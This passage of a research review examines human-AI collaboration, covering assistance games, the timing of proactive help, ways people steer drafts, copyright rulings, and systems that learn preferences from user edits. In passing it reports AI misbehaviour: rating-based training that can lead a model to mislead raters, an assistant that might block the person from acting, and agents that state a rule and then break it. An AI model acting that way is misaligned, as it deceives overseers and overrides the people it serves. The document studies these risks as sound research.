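E is the average over possible outcomes. At each step t, s is the state of the work, aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ is the assistant's. R is the reward for that step, which depends on the hidden goal θ, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The assistant has access to the history of actions but not to θ, so it must infer the goal from the person's actions.

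Horvitz's rule requires a designer to assign a utility to asking a question. In an assistance game, the value of a question or a cautious first step comes from the better actions it makes possible later. The reward also depends on the person's actual goal instead of their approval. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes a weakness of training on human ratings, which can encourage a model to mislead raters into thinking it is helpful.

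Computing a good strategy is difficult when there are many possible goals. Earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft where the goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Only the person sees the blueprint. Each correct block placed or removed earns one point, and each mistake loses one.

With a standard learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could teach it to stop the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself. In their algorithm, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next moves, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The assistant practised with a simulated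 person based partly on recordings of five people building houses.

They then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human expert's recorded actions, and with an expert human. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the others.

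This shows that an assistant can infer a detailed goal from actions and small corrections when the goal is fixed and the person can see it. The analyst has no blueprint, and may not have noticed that the outcome measure hasn't been chosen. If the person doesn't know θ either, their actions reveal little about it, and an assistant may learn a preference that the person never formed. The experiment also didn't test clarifying questions, because the assistant could only move around and place or break blocks.

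Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models in which messages are the actions. One model plays a person with a described task, and another judges whether the conversation completed it. This would train a model for multi-turn collaboration and should reward it for asking when a request is ambiguous. The training would still depend on how well the simulated person resembles real people, including those who haven't decided what they want.

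### What people make of unrequested help

Experiments with people have mixed results on when a system should take the initiative. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) varied how help arrived while keeping its content the same. They gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles and a budget that shrank with every second that passed and every move the AI made. A third worked without help, and a third pressed a button to get it. The rest set a timer before each puzzle, and help arrived whenever they had been inactive for the chosen time. An ordinary search algorithm supplied the moves, so the study tests the timing of help, not language models.

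Both kinds of help reduced wasted moves, but neither group got significantly further than people working alone. The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 and the button group at 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how often participants had used help or how far they had got. The type of help may have affected both, so the adjusted result is weak evidence that people prefer the timer.

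In Luo and colleagues' study, people in the button group typically asked for help after a pause longer than about 92% of their other pauses in the same puzzle. A long pause is therefore some evidence that a person wants help, but the finding doesn't show that most long pauses mean this, because the person may be thinking. Among those who had worked alone, ten of the 12 who planned their moves said they would have preferred help on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error would have preferred help after failed attempts. A single estimate of p from inactivity would suit one group better than the other.

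The stage of the work matters too. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that suggests how to organise a conversation, for instance by moving a tangent into a separate branch. Suggestions take effect only if the user approves them. Six people used it for 15 minutes to design a hardware product, and used ChatGPT for a similar task. One welcomed suggestions while brainstorming but not after settling on a direction, when new branches would interrupt the work. Another ignored them when confident and welcomed them when short of ideas. In Horvitz's terms, both p and the disruption caused by an unwanted suggestion had changed.

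Some of these participants had rarely branched a conversation before, and said the suggestions reminded them to do it. An unrequested suggestion can give people more control by pointing out a choice they would have missed. But one participant warned that a very proactive system could leave people merely clicking accept, with an "empty head". Some wanted more options than accepting or rejecting, and one wanted to put a suggestion aside for later. Six people are too few to establish how common these reactions are, but the reactions do suggest that a system should let people defer suggestions.

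In programming, the evidence is more favourable to systems that take the initiative. Luo and colleagues describe a user study by Chen and colleagues in which a coding assistant used the developer's code and chat history to offer timely suggestions, which improved productivity and user experience. Programmers can often test a suggestion by running it, so a bad one does less harm. Running the code doesn't help them judge a suggestion about what the program should do or which outcome an analysis should measure. Luo and colleagues also describe a study by Kuang and colleagues of people looking for usability problems in software. Participants preferred to receive suggestions just after a possible problem occurred, but the timing had no clear effect on their performance.

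### Showing assumptions before generating

All these systems have to guess whether the person wants something. A different approach is to show the person what the model has assumed while the assumptions are still easy to change. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes a system that does this, Google DeepMind's Proactive Co-Creator, which makes images, stories and videos. Wang and Pushkarna are concerned about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. Once people have a polished draft, they tend to edit it instead of asking whether it was the right thing to make.

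After the user enters a request, the system shows three things before it generates anything. The first is a diagram of the people and objects in the scene, with solid borders around those the user mentioned and dashed borders around those the model added. The second is a list of attributes such as lighting or narrative tone, with alternatives. The third is a set of clarifying questions, each with three to five answers and a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the model. Users can edit all of this and set how freely the model fills gaps. The system then combines the edits into a revised request, which the user can check.

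For the policy brief, a dashed box reading "outcome: employment after six months" would have shown the analyst the most important choice before there was a draft to defend. Displaying assumptions also helps with the main gap in Horvitz's rule, because the model doesn't first have to estimate the probability that an assumption is wrong. The model still has to recognise that it is making an assumption, and a long list could hide the outcome measure among choices about headings and tone. Agents that stop for approval too often run a similar risk.

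The evidence that this approach works is thin. Wang and Pushkarna recruited eight colleagues from their own institution, five of them in AI research and engineering, who watched a demonstration, used the system for half an hour and filled in a questionnaire. The study had no control group, and participants compared the system with their usual tools from memory. They rated its effect on their sense of agency at 4.1 on average, on a scale where 3 means preserved and 5 means increased. All eight said that the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual tools did. One said that the questions had exposed things they hadn't thought through.

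Ratings of ownership and authorship varied much more, with averages of 3.2 and 2.8. One participant had chosen between options at every step and by the end no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted. A menu can steer a person even if they make every choice themselves. If the model offered the analyst four ways of measuring employment, picking one would feel like a decision, but the brief would still leave out earnings. Wang and Pushkarna chose to measure how much control people felt they had, so their results can't show whether the questions changed who made which decisions. They call for controlled comparisons with systems that let people criticise a finished draft. For the analyst, the most useful comparison would measure how often people notice and change an assumption that conflicts with their goals, both before and after they see a draft.

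## Giving the person ways to steer and correct shared work

Even a model that asks good questions will sometimes produce something the person doesn't want, so the person needs a way to change it. Writing and design tools offer some mix of seven operations: prompting, choosing among options, accepting or rejecting, editing directly, regenerating a marked part, editing an outline or other intermediate step, and reverting. These operations differ in what they let the person express, how much effort they take, and which decisions they leave to the model.

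### From prompting to reverting

A prompt can express almost anything the person can put into words. *Creative Wand* (Lin, Agarwal and Riedl, 2022) distinguishes instructions about a whole work from instructions about a detail, and messages about what to do next from comments on what is already there. A prompt box accepts all of these, so the analyst can ask for a brief based on earnings or complain about one sentence. Finding out how the model interpreted a prompt can take much longer than typing it.

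The model also fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, which is a lot even when the prompt is detailed. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office describes asking Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in a robe and glasses, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified the weather, lighting and framing. Gemini left out the detailed woodwork that the Office had requested, chose the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

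Choosing among options lets people express preferences they can recognise but not describe, such as a liking for one tone over another. It takes only as long as reading the options. But a model that offers five continuations also limits what they can choose, as when the menu of employment measures left out earnings.

Accepting or rejecting a suggestion is quicker still, but the person can only take or leave the whole suggestion, so its size matters. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Paramveer Dhillon and colleagues had 131 people write argumentative texts without AI, with suggestions for the next sentence, and with suggestions for the next paragraph. Paragraph suggestions improved the quality and speed of writing, especially for people who didn't write regularly, while sentence suggestions did not significantly improve either. However, people felt moderately less ownership of text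 they had written with AI help, and were less satisfied.

A plausible reason is that a paragraph contains a claim, its evidence and their order, so a writer who accepts one makes several decisions at once. This can improve the text while reducing the writer's part in it. The experiment used older models, and a current model might well improve quality more, even with single sentences. The effect of better suggestions on ownership is harder to predict, because people would have less reason to change them.

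Direct editing gives the person the most precise control over wording, but it is slow and requires the person to be able to write the better version. Its main weakness in the policy brief is that editing the text doesn't change the decisions behind it. If the analyst changes "employment" to "earnings" in the summary, the figures below it will still show employment until someone reruns the analysis.

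When a person marks part of the work for the model to regenerate, the rest stays fixed. The person can show where the problem is and often say how to fix it, but the model generates the replacement. The person has to wait for the new version and reread it, and may lose something good in the old one. In text, the new version may also contradict a part the person didn't mark, as when a new findings paragraph conflicts with the summary.

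In *PaintCopilot*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a painting program that lets an artist select a region for the AI to paint in, interrupt it partway through and revise its brushstrokes afterwards. The four artists they interviewed beforehand wanted an AI to change only what they asked it to. After ten artists had used the program for two weeks, Wen and colleagues concluded that the artists' sense of agency depended not only on how much work they delegated but also on whether they could keep adjusting the direction, extent and permanence of what the AI added.

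Editing an outline or another intermediate step lets the person change a decision before the rest of the work depends on it. Replacing one line in an analysis plan takes less effort than correcting every sentence based on it. But the model still turns the plan into text, and the system's design determines which decisions appear in the plan.

A person who reverts a change indicates only that an earlier version was better. Reverting takes almost no effort once the person has noticed the problem, which makes it safer to try the other operations. But reverting to a version the model drafted also restores the decisions the model made in it. If the model's first draft made the analyst's brief about employment, the analyst could undo every change from that afternoon and the brief would still be about employment.

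### Chat and the shared editor

In a plain chat window, people can prompt, choose and ask for another attempt, but they have to copy the text elsewhere to edit it. A shared editor puts the document beside the chat, and both the person and the model can edit it. *Beyond chat* (Ocampo, Bown and Grace, 2025) tested whether this would involve people more in the writing.

For their first study, in June 2023, they asked 23 visitors at a Sydney museum to write a very short science fiction story with GPT-3.5. Twelve used only chat, and 11 also had a shared editor. The editor group reported more often that the story contained their own words, and the chat group agreed more strongly that the AI had done most of the work. None of these differences was statistically significant in this small sample, although the paper's abstract presents them as findings. The written answers are more informative. One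 person in the chat group compared the experience to giving someone a cake recipe and letting them bake it, and felt a little like a cheat despite having supplied all the ideas. People in the editor group more often wrote something first and then asked the AI to improve or extend it.

In the second study, in August 2024, Ocampo and colleagues gave 25 people an improved version based on GPT-4o. The first version had to return the whole text to change a word, while the new one could add, replace or delete a particular passage. Twenty of the 25 described the experience as highly enjoyable, and several preferred it to ChatGPT, which one participant said would rewrite an entire passage to change one paragraph. The study had no chat-only group, so these comparisons rely on memory. Two participants who said the AI had done most of the work thought the editor made no difference.

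In the shared editor, some writers couldn't tell which edits were the AI's. One finished without knowing which parts were their own, and another had to read slowly through the text to find the changes. The writers who asked for clearer attribution also said they had done most of the work themselves, but neither they nor the researchers could easily check this against the finished text.

People can correct only the changes they find. Without marks, they have to reread the whole document to check a small edit, and the longer the document, the more likely they are to skim. Provenance marks, which record where each passage came from, let an analyst go straight to what the model changed. If several people will review a brief, the marks should also show who last altered a passage and which instruction prompted the change, because a change to a finding deserves a closer look if the analyst didn't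 ask for it.

Marks on words can still miss the most important decisions. The model wrote the whole first draft of the brief, so every sentence would carry the same mark, and nothing would draw attention to the choice of employment. The analyst would also need a list of the choices behind the text, like the assumptions some systems show before generating anything.

A useful version history lets the person take back one change while keeping later ones, and flags any figures or sentences that depended on the reversed change. Suppose the analyst rewrites the summary and then notices that the model had altered the comparison group an hour earlier. An ordinary undo command would remove the new summary before it reached the mistake. People also have to know that the history exists. One participant in the second study asked for a button to reverse the AI's contributions, although the program already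 had an undo button.

Researchers have kept much more detailed histories than most writers ever see. CoAuthor, a dataset that Mina Lee, Percy Liang and Qian Yang published in 2022, covers 1,445 sessions in which 63 writers wrote stories and essays with GPT-3. The writers could request up to five suggestions at a time. The logs include each keystroke, the suggestions shown and the writer's choice, so a researcher can replay a session and trace which words came from the writer and which from the model. A researcher can see, for example, that a writer took the third suggestion and changed half of it, but can't tell from the logs what the writer would have written without seeing any suggestions.

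### Exposing the steps in between

Two systems from 2026 let people correct the model's intermediate decisions before it produces the finished work. *Incipit* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes one for writing fiction. The writer answers five rounds of questions about the story. The system then searches a collection of 1,455 "axioms", reusable statements about human experience or storytelling. One axiom is that desire ultimately pursues an illusion about time. The system uses the axioms the writer confirms to build a plan at three levels: premises and characters, then the main events, then chapters and scenes. Before the model writes any prose, the writer can edit each level, or regenerate one chapter outline and keep the others.

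Some of these edits don't reach the prose. If the writer changes one of the story's core ideas in the plan, the part of the system that writes scenes still uses the version it saved earlier. The system also doesn't recheck existing chapter outlines when the main events change, and it keeps no full history of the plan. The writer can therefore edit the plan but may not be able to change the story by doing so. Designers of any editable plan should check that editing it changes what the model does next.

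Liu and Zhao have not yet tested Incipit with users and don't claim that it improves writing. They propose an experiment in which each writer would work in three ways: with ordinary chat, with the questions and plan but no axioms, and with the full system. Judges would rate the results without knowing which method produced them. This design would separate the value of the axioms from the value of planning, and logs would show which parts of the plan writers edited or ignored. Liu and Zhao also want to test for harm, since a suggested axiom could narrow the ideas a writer considers, as a menu of five continuations can.

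The other system does have some evidence from users. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) describes a program that animates drawings of several objects, such as a bird on a branch. From a sketch and a short description of the motion, the AI first proposes which pen strokes belong to which object. Once the user has settled that, it proposes a path for each object. At each step, the program waits for the user to accept the proposal, repair it by hand or ask for a new one, with or without written feedback. It produces the animation only after the user has settled the paths.

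Trinh and colleagues asked eight people, all in their early twenties, to prepare two animations by hand and two with the AI's proposals. The median time fell from 233 seconds to 72, and the typical participant saved 71.4% of their time. Participants rated their control about the same, with medians of 5.5 out of 7 by hand and 6 with the AI.

Participants accepted 27 of the 32 proposals immediately. Four of the five they changed were motion paths. In interviews, they said they fixed small errors by hand because a new attempt might spoil the parts that were already right. They asked for a new attempt when the whole motion was wrong, such as when an object moved the wrong way, because describing the change was easier than redrawing the path. In two of the three cases where they asked for a new path, they then finished it by hand. This is a good reason to offer both kinds of correction, and to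 let people lock the parts they like before the model tries again, which Trinh and colleagues recommend for future systems.

It is less clear how much the checkpoints themselves contributed. The study didn't test a version that produced the animation in one go, so the time saved may come simply from having an AI do the work. Ratings of control also don't measure whether people caught the errors that mattered. Participants said they sometimes accepted an imperfect proposal because fixing it wasn't worth the wait, or because they expected the final step to smooth it out. That is reasonable for a short animation of a bird, but an analyst could approve "outcome: employment" at a checkpoint just as quickly and miss an error that matters.

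### Copyright as an outside test

Copyright law provides an independent view of these operations, because US authorities have had to decide which of them make a person the author of what a model produces. Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words or images of a work, but not its ideas or facts. In its 2025 report, which drew on more than 10,000 public comments, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copyright doesn't extend to material where a human had too little control over the expression. It judges each case separately, but its general views are fairly clear:

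| What the person does | The Office's view | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a prompt | Not enough with current tools | The cat with the newspaper |
| Picks one output | Not authorship in itself | Choosing one image from a set |
| Supplies their own work | Copyright covers whatever remains perceptible in the output | A hand-drawn mask with roses, still visible in the AI's realistic version |
| Selects and arranges several outputs | Copyright can cover the arrangement, but not the outputs themselves | A comic book combining the author's text with AI images |
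| Edits the output or regenerates chosen parts | Copyright can cover the result if the changes are original enough | Replacing a marked region of an image |

The Office compares prompting to commissioning a work from an artist. Courts have held that a client who only describes what the work should look like is not a joint author, because the artist decides how to carry out the description. The Office adds that its conclusion could change if better tools let prompts control the expression. Systems that automatically rewrite a user's prompt could strengthen that conclusion.

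The most serious objection is that some people revise a prompt dozens or even hundreds of times, responding to each result. Several commenters argued that this amounts to control, and one compared it to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it matches the picture in their mind. The Copyright Office answered that copyright rewards originality and not effort, so the hours spent don't count. It also said that a revised prompt works in the same way as the first one, by "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. By contrast, Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and made the movements himself.

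This answer is convincing for an image generator that starts afresh with each prompt. It is weaker for a language model that keeps the existing draft and changes only the sentence the user mentions, because the user's corrections accumulate as brushstrokes do. The Office partly allows for this by treating tools for editing chosen regions differently from prompts alone, and it mentions an editor in ChatGPT where users can change the text or highlight passages for the model to work on. Other countries have been more receptive to the objection. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user as the author of an AI-generated image, citing more than 150 prompts and the user's later adjustments. Under Japanese guidelines, the number of attempts is one factor among several.

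Copyright is a limited test of control because it focuses on expression. An analyst who insisted on measuring earnings in the employment brief but left all the writing to the model would effectively control the conclusion, yet might own none of the text. If the model settled the conclusion and the analyst then rewrote every sentence, the analyst would probably own the wording.

Two American court cases have tested the Office's position. Stephen Thaler tried to register an image that he said a computer had created autonomously. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025 because copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. Thaler had said that he played no role in generating the image, so the ruling doesn't settle how much a person must steer the work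 to count as its author.

Jason Allen's case is closer to ordinary shared work. He prompted the image generator Midjourney, picked his favourite result, revised it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The finished picture won an art award at a state fair. In August 2025 Allen asked a federal court in Colorado to rule in his favour, comparing his use of AI to the use of a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph in 1884, after the defendant had argued that a machine made it, but the court relied on the photographer's own choices, such as the sitter's pose, costume and arrangement.

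In its January reply, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office argues that Allen's prompts supplied ideas and that Midjourney determined the image. It agrees that his later edits added creative work of his own, and says it would have registered them if he had disclaimed the part that Midjourney generated, but he refused. This disclaimer requirement gives writers and designers a reason to keep provenance records, since they need to know what the model generated before they can disclaim it.

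Law360 listed no ruling in the case as of June 2026. A decision may not settle how much prompting makes someone an author, since the court could uphold the refusal simply because Allen wouldn't limit his claim.

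## Adapting the model to one person's edits and choices

Many systems try to learn from a person's corrections, usually without retraining the model. They store what the person changed, infer a preference from it, retrieve the preferences that seem to fit the current task, and add them to the model's instructions. The same model can therefore serve many people with different preferences, and the system can show people their own preferences in plain language.

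A stored preference also lets the system make decisions on the person's behalf. The person then keeps control only if the system has inferred the preference correctly, or if they can tell when it hasn't.

### How CIPHER learns from edits

An influential early example is CIPHER, an algorithm that Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, designed for writing assistants. It handles each new task as follows:

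1. CIPHER compares the task with earlier ones and picks the most similar (one or five of them in the experiments).
2. The model merges the preferences stored with those tasks into one description, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The model writes a draft with that description in its instructions.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. If the edits exceed a set threshold, the model infers a preference that would explain them, and CIPHER stores it with the task. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

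Gao and colleagues measure success by how much editing the user still has to do. The cost over T tasks is

C = Σₜ d(yₜ, yₜ′)

Here yₜ is the model's draft for task t and yₜ′ is the user's final version. The edit distance d is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the final version, so d is zero if the user changes nothing.

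CIPHER was tested on 200 article summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and simulated the user, whose preferences depended on the kind of document. Compared with a system that learned nothing, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the number of token edits by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The average summary still needed about 165 token edits, compared with 33 when the model was given the true preference. Two simpler systems learned a single preference for all documents. For summaries, they did worse than the system that learned nothing, because a wrong preference pushed the drafts further from what the user wanted.

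People played only a small part in the evaluation. Three people edited a sample of summaries and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But they were following preferences the researchers had given them, so the result doesn't show that CIPHER can learn what a person actually wants.

### Two explanations for the same edits

Suppose the analyst edits one sentence in each of three paragraphs of the job-training brief. The table counts whole words instead of tokens.

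| Model's draft | Analyst's version | Edit distance | Weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme clearly raised employment. | The scheme may have raised employment. | 2 | The comparison group had less work experience |
| The course helped people over 50 most. | The course may have helped people over 50 most. | 2 | Only 30 people over 50 took it |
| Renewing the scheme will save money. | Renewing the scheme might save money. | 1 | The claim depends on a forecast |

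The total cost is 5. The analyst may prefer cautious prose everywhere, or may want the wording to match the evidence, which happened to be weak in all three cases. Both explanations fit every edit, so studying these three paragraphs more closely won't show which is correct.

An edit to a well-supported claim would help show whether an analyst wants caution everywhere or only where the evidence is weak. Suppose a complete attendance register shows that 360 of 400 people finished the course, and a model that has learned to be cautious writes that "most people appear to have finished". If the analyst changes this to "360 of the 400 people finished", it is much more likely that they want caution only where the evidence is weak. If they leave the sentence alone, this is only weak evidence that they want caution everywhere, because they may have skimmed it. The system could also ask the analyst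 which they prefer.

CIPHER could easily miss this distinction because it retrieves preferences from tasks with similar content. The attendance paragraph is about the same scheme as the other three, even though its evidence is much stronger.

The example also shows a weakness of minimising edit distance. Replacing "employment" with "earnings" in the first sentence would add only 1 to the total, the same as replacing "will" with "might", although it would change what the brief is about. A system that minimises edit distance therefore gives no extra weight to getting the most important decisions right.

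### What has improved since 2024

Later methods infer preferences more accurately. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes one called PROSE. It writes a draft based on its current guess about the user's preferences, compares the draft with the user's own text, revises the guess and tries again. It then drops any preference that the user's earlier texts don't support.

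PROSE scored about 73 and CIPHER about 40 on a scale where 0 is a model with no information about the user and 100 is one that knows the user's true preferences. Most of that gap came from better-worded prompts, since a one-step version of PROSE that worked like CIPHER scored about 61. Showing the model the user's earlier texts scored about 84, and combining them with PROSE scored about 88. A list of preferences is still useful, because people can read and correct it more easily than old texts. But checking the list against earlier texts wouldn't settle the question about the analyst, since both explanations fit all three edits.

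Misra et al. (2025), in *Principled Fine-Tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, instead trained the model on edits. They treated each edit as several kinds of feedback at once, which worked better on CIPHER's two tasks than using any one kind. However, retraining a model for each user is expensive, and Gao and colleagues had avoided it partly because it can invalidate the safety testing done before release.

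Other recent work tests whether a model acts on a preference it has stored. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they often recalled a preference correctly but failed to follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, found the same problem in coding agents. They collected corrections from one programmer's work over about two months, then gave agents new tasks to which the same preferences applied. Agents followed 32% of the preferences without any record of them, 42.5% with the memory system Mem0, and 55% when all the rules were in their instructions. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

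Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, a system that turns a correction into a rule with a stated scope and exceptions. Where possible, it also prepares a check that runs while the agent works, and sends anything that fails back to the agent to revise. In one test with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, agents broke at least one preference in 39% of steps with TellOnce and 82% with the best competing system. They did their tasks about equally well with either. These checks suit a rule such as "delete temporary files" better than a preference for measured prose, which another model has to judge.

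Memory can also save people effort over several sessions. In *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on problems with simulated users over 20 sessions each. Agents that kept notes on users' preferences generally solved more problems and needed fewer corrections, with the largest gains in the early sessions. One small model solved slightly fewer problems with memory than without it until the researchers trained it to write better notes. In a follow-up with 19 people, participants found agents with memory more personalised and proactive, but the agents had trouble carrying preferences from one kind of work to another.

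Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, who may be easier to learn from than people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran similar experiments with both. When GPT-4o played the user, two simple learning methods needed only one edited summary to beat a system that learned nothing. With 30 people, one of the methods brought no significant improvement. The other did, but only eight people used it, and they seemed mostly to cut sentences without rewriting any. The model correctly noted that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but its later summaries were no shorter.

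Gröner and Chiou's results show that success with simulated users is weak evidence that a system will work with people. The simulated user never got tired, and its style was more extreme and more consistent than people's. Gröner and Chiou used an older model and left out the retrieval step that CIPHER depends on, so their results don't show that newer systems fail with people.

### How learned preferences go wrong

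Current models apply stored preferences far too widely. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same stored preference and request, but the preference was relevant in one and circumstances made it unsuitable in the other. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of the pairs, and got both answers right in only 4–18%. In one case, a user who normally drank only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told them to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

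The models did better when they could choose from four prepared replies. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66% of pairs this way, compared with 9% when it wrote its own answers. A stricter instruction to check whether a preference applied also helped, but GPT-6 Astra still used the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs, down from 71%. The situations were synthetic and another model judged the written answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to real use. *OP-Bench* (2026) suggests that models use preferences where they don't apply because they pay more attention to stored memories than to the user's current question. If the analyst has to keep removing the same hedge from well-supported sentences, the model may have this problem.

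A preference can also change after the system has learned it. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) changed simulated users' preferences partway through an experiment. One agent could ask questions before acting but couldn't learn from corrections afterwards. Once it had notes it treated as reliable, it rarely asked questions and kept making the same mistakes. On simulated household tasks, it succeeded 36% of the time after the change, less often than an agent with no memory (45%). An agent that could both ask questions and learn from corrections succeeded about 69% of the time.

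Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of mistakes for an agent that does both. Over T tasks, it grows in proportion to

K + γ × T × m⁻ᵠ

K is the number of times the preferences change, and γ is the share of tasks where the agent can't tell what the person wants. On those tasks it asks up to q questions, each of which divides the remaining possibilities by m. The first term is small because the agent makes only one mistake after each change before the person corrects it. This assumes the person notices the mistake. If the council's priorities shift from employment to earnings and the analyst doesn't realise that the brief still measures employment, the agent will keep making the same mistake.

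Some of the preferences a system records come from the model rather than the user. Suppose the model's first brief uses employment as the outcome measure and the analyst doesn't object. A system that treats acceptance as approval may record a preference for employment and use it in later briefs. After a year, its records would show a consistent preference that the analyst never formed. CIPHER has a milder form of this problem. Whenever the user makes few or no edits, it stores the preference it has just used, so a wrong guess gains support each time the user skims a draft without correcting it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues observed that a draft unduly influences the text people end up with, so in their own tests the simulated user wrote each text independently. Writing independently gives the system better evidence but removes much of the reason for having a writing assistant. A less disruptive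 safeguard is to record where each preference came from. If a preference first appeared in the model's draft and no instruction or edit supports it, the system should treat it as a guess.

Finally, edit distance can fall because the person has stopped correcting. Gröner and Chiou point out that an unedited summary may be excellent, or its reader may have made little effort. They excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, on the assumption that they weren't taking the task seriously. A system that minimises edit distance would have counted all 16 as satisfied. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people told to edit a paragraph until it reflected their opinion made far fewer and smaller edits than the researchers had expected. Even people who do edit may address only some of what bothers them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs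 from User-Edits* (2026) includes simulated "weak" users who act on only a few of their preferences each time.

Edits still carry some information about the person. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), editing a model's text brought it closer to the participant's own style. To find out why a user is making fewer edits, a system could, with their consent, occasionally write a draft without the learned preferences. If the user edits that draft just as little, the preferences probably didn't cause the drop.

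### Trusting an agent one helped to build

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives a reason for caution about fixing these failures by letting people inspect and correct what the system has inferred about them. Twelve people in the UK helped design agents to represent their views on household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each participant from a survey, and the participant corrected it in an interview. The participant and the agent then answered the same three questions. Where their answers differed significantly, Fell used the participant's comments to update the description and ran the test again.

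Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when people and agents separately answered questions about new scenarios, some agents agreed with their person every time and others almost never. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and the agents never chose a neutral option. Some people objected to slowing electric car charging while renewable power was scarce, because they might need the car urgently. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on this question, the agent was in favour of slowing the charging.

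Participants hadn't seen these later comparisons when they rated their agents. They had mostly seen cases where the agent agreed with them, either at first or after another correction. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine", and suggests that people may also have wanted the agents they had helped to make to succeed. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds to match it, so agreement can grow because the person's view has changed.

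The corrections could also generalise badly. One participant opposed a social tariff, a discounted energy price for households that struggle with their bills. The agent kept supporting such tariffs until researchers explicitly stated the participant's opposition in the description. The agent then opposed a new proposal involving a social tariff, although the participant was neutral on it.

The study had no comparison group of people who received a finished agent, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. It was also small, and many participants had no settled views on the questions, so some of the disagreement may reflect people changing their minds from one day to the next. The gap between approval and later performance is still a good reason to test learned preferences on new cases. The analyst could decide how to word a few findings before seeing the model's version, then compare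 the two.

### Visible, editable, limited and temporary

The most basic design choice is whether people can see what the system has learned. Gao and colleagues and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues both count readable preferences as an advantage of their methods, but neither tested whether people read or correct them. A list on a settings page is easy to forget, so the analyst would be more likely to catch an error if each draft showed which preferences shaped it.

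People should also be able to edit or delete a preference, and the change should affect the next draft. TellOnce shows that a rule in the model's instructions may have little effect, so letting the analyst rewrite a rule does not guarantee them control over the drafts.

A preference also needs a scope. TellOnce tries to work out whether a correction applies to one task, one project or everything, and doesn't activate a rule until its meaning and scope are clear. *DoubleAgents* (2025), which describes an agent that helps with outreach emails, has the model record the circumstances of each edit as well as the change. A narrow scope is usually the safer default because the analyst will notice having to repeat a correction, but may not notice when a preference applied too widely changes other documents. The system can start with one project and offer to extend the preference when the analyst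 makes the same edit elsewhere.

When DoubleAgents learns from edits to emails, it considers only format and style and ignores changes to content such as dates. That would be a sensible rule for the brief. A system can safely remember that the analyst likes short paragraphs, but it should ask which outcome measure to use each time, because the right measure depends on what the council wants to know.

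It is less clear when preferences should expire. TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it, which suits a lasting habit such as deleting temporary files. This works less well for a preference tied to this year's council priorities, since nobody may remember to retract it. An expiry date would limit how long an outdated preference stays in use, but deleting a preference without notice would force the analyst to teach it again. The system could instead ask whether the preference still applies. After the three edits to the brief, a good stored note might read: "Soften claims that have weak evidence. Apply this only to the job-training brief. This preference was inferred from three edits and has not been confirmed. Ask again at the next evaluation."

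## Training a model on feedback from many users

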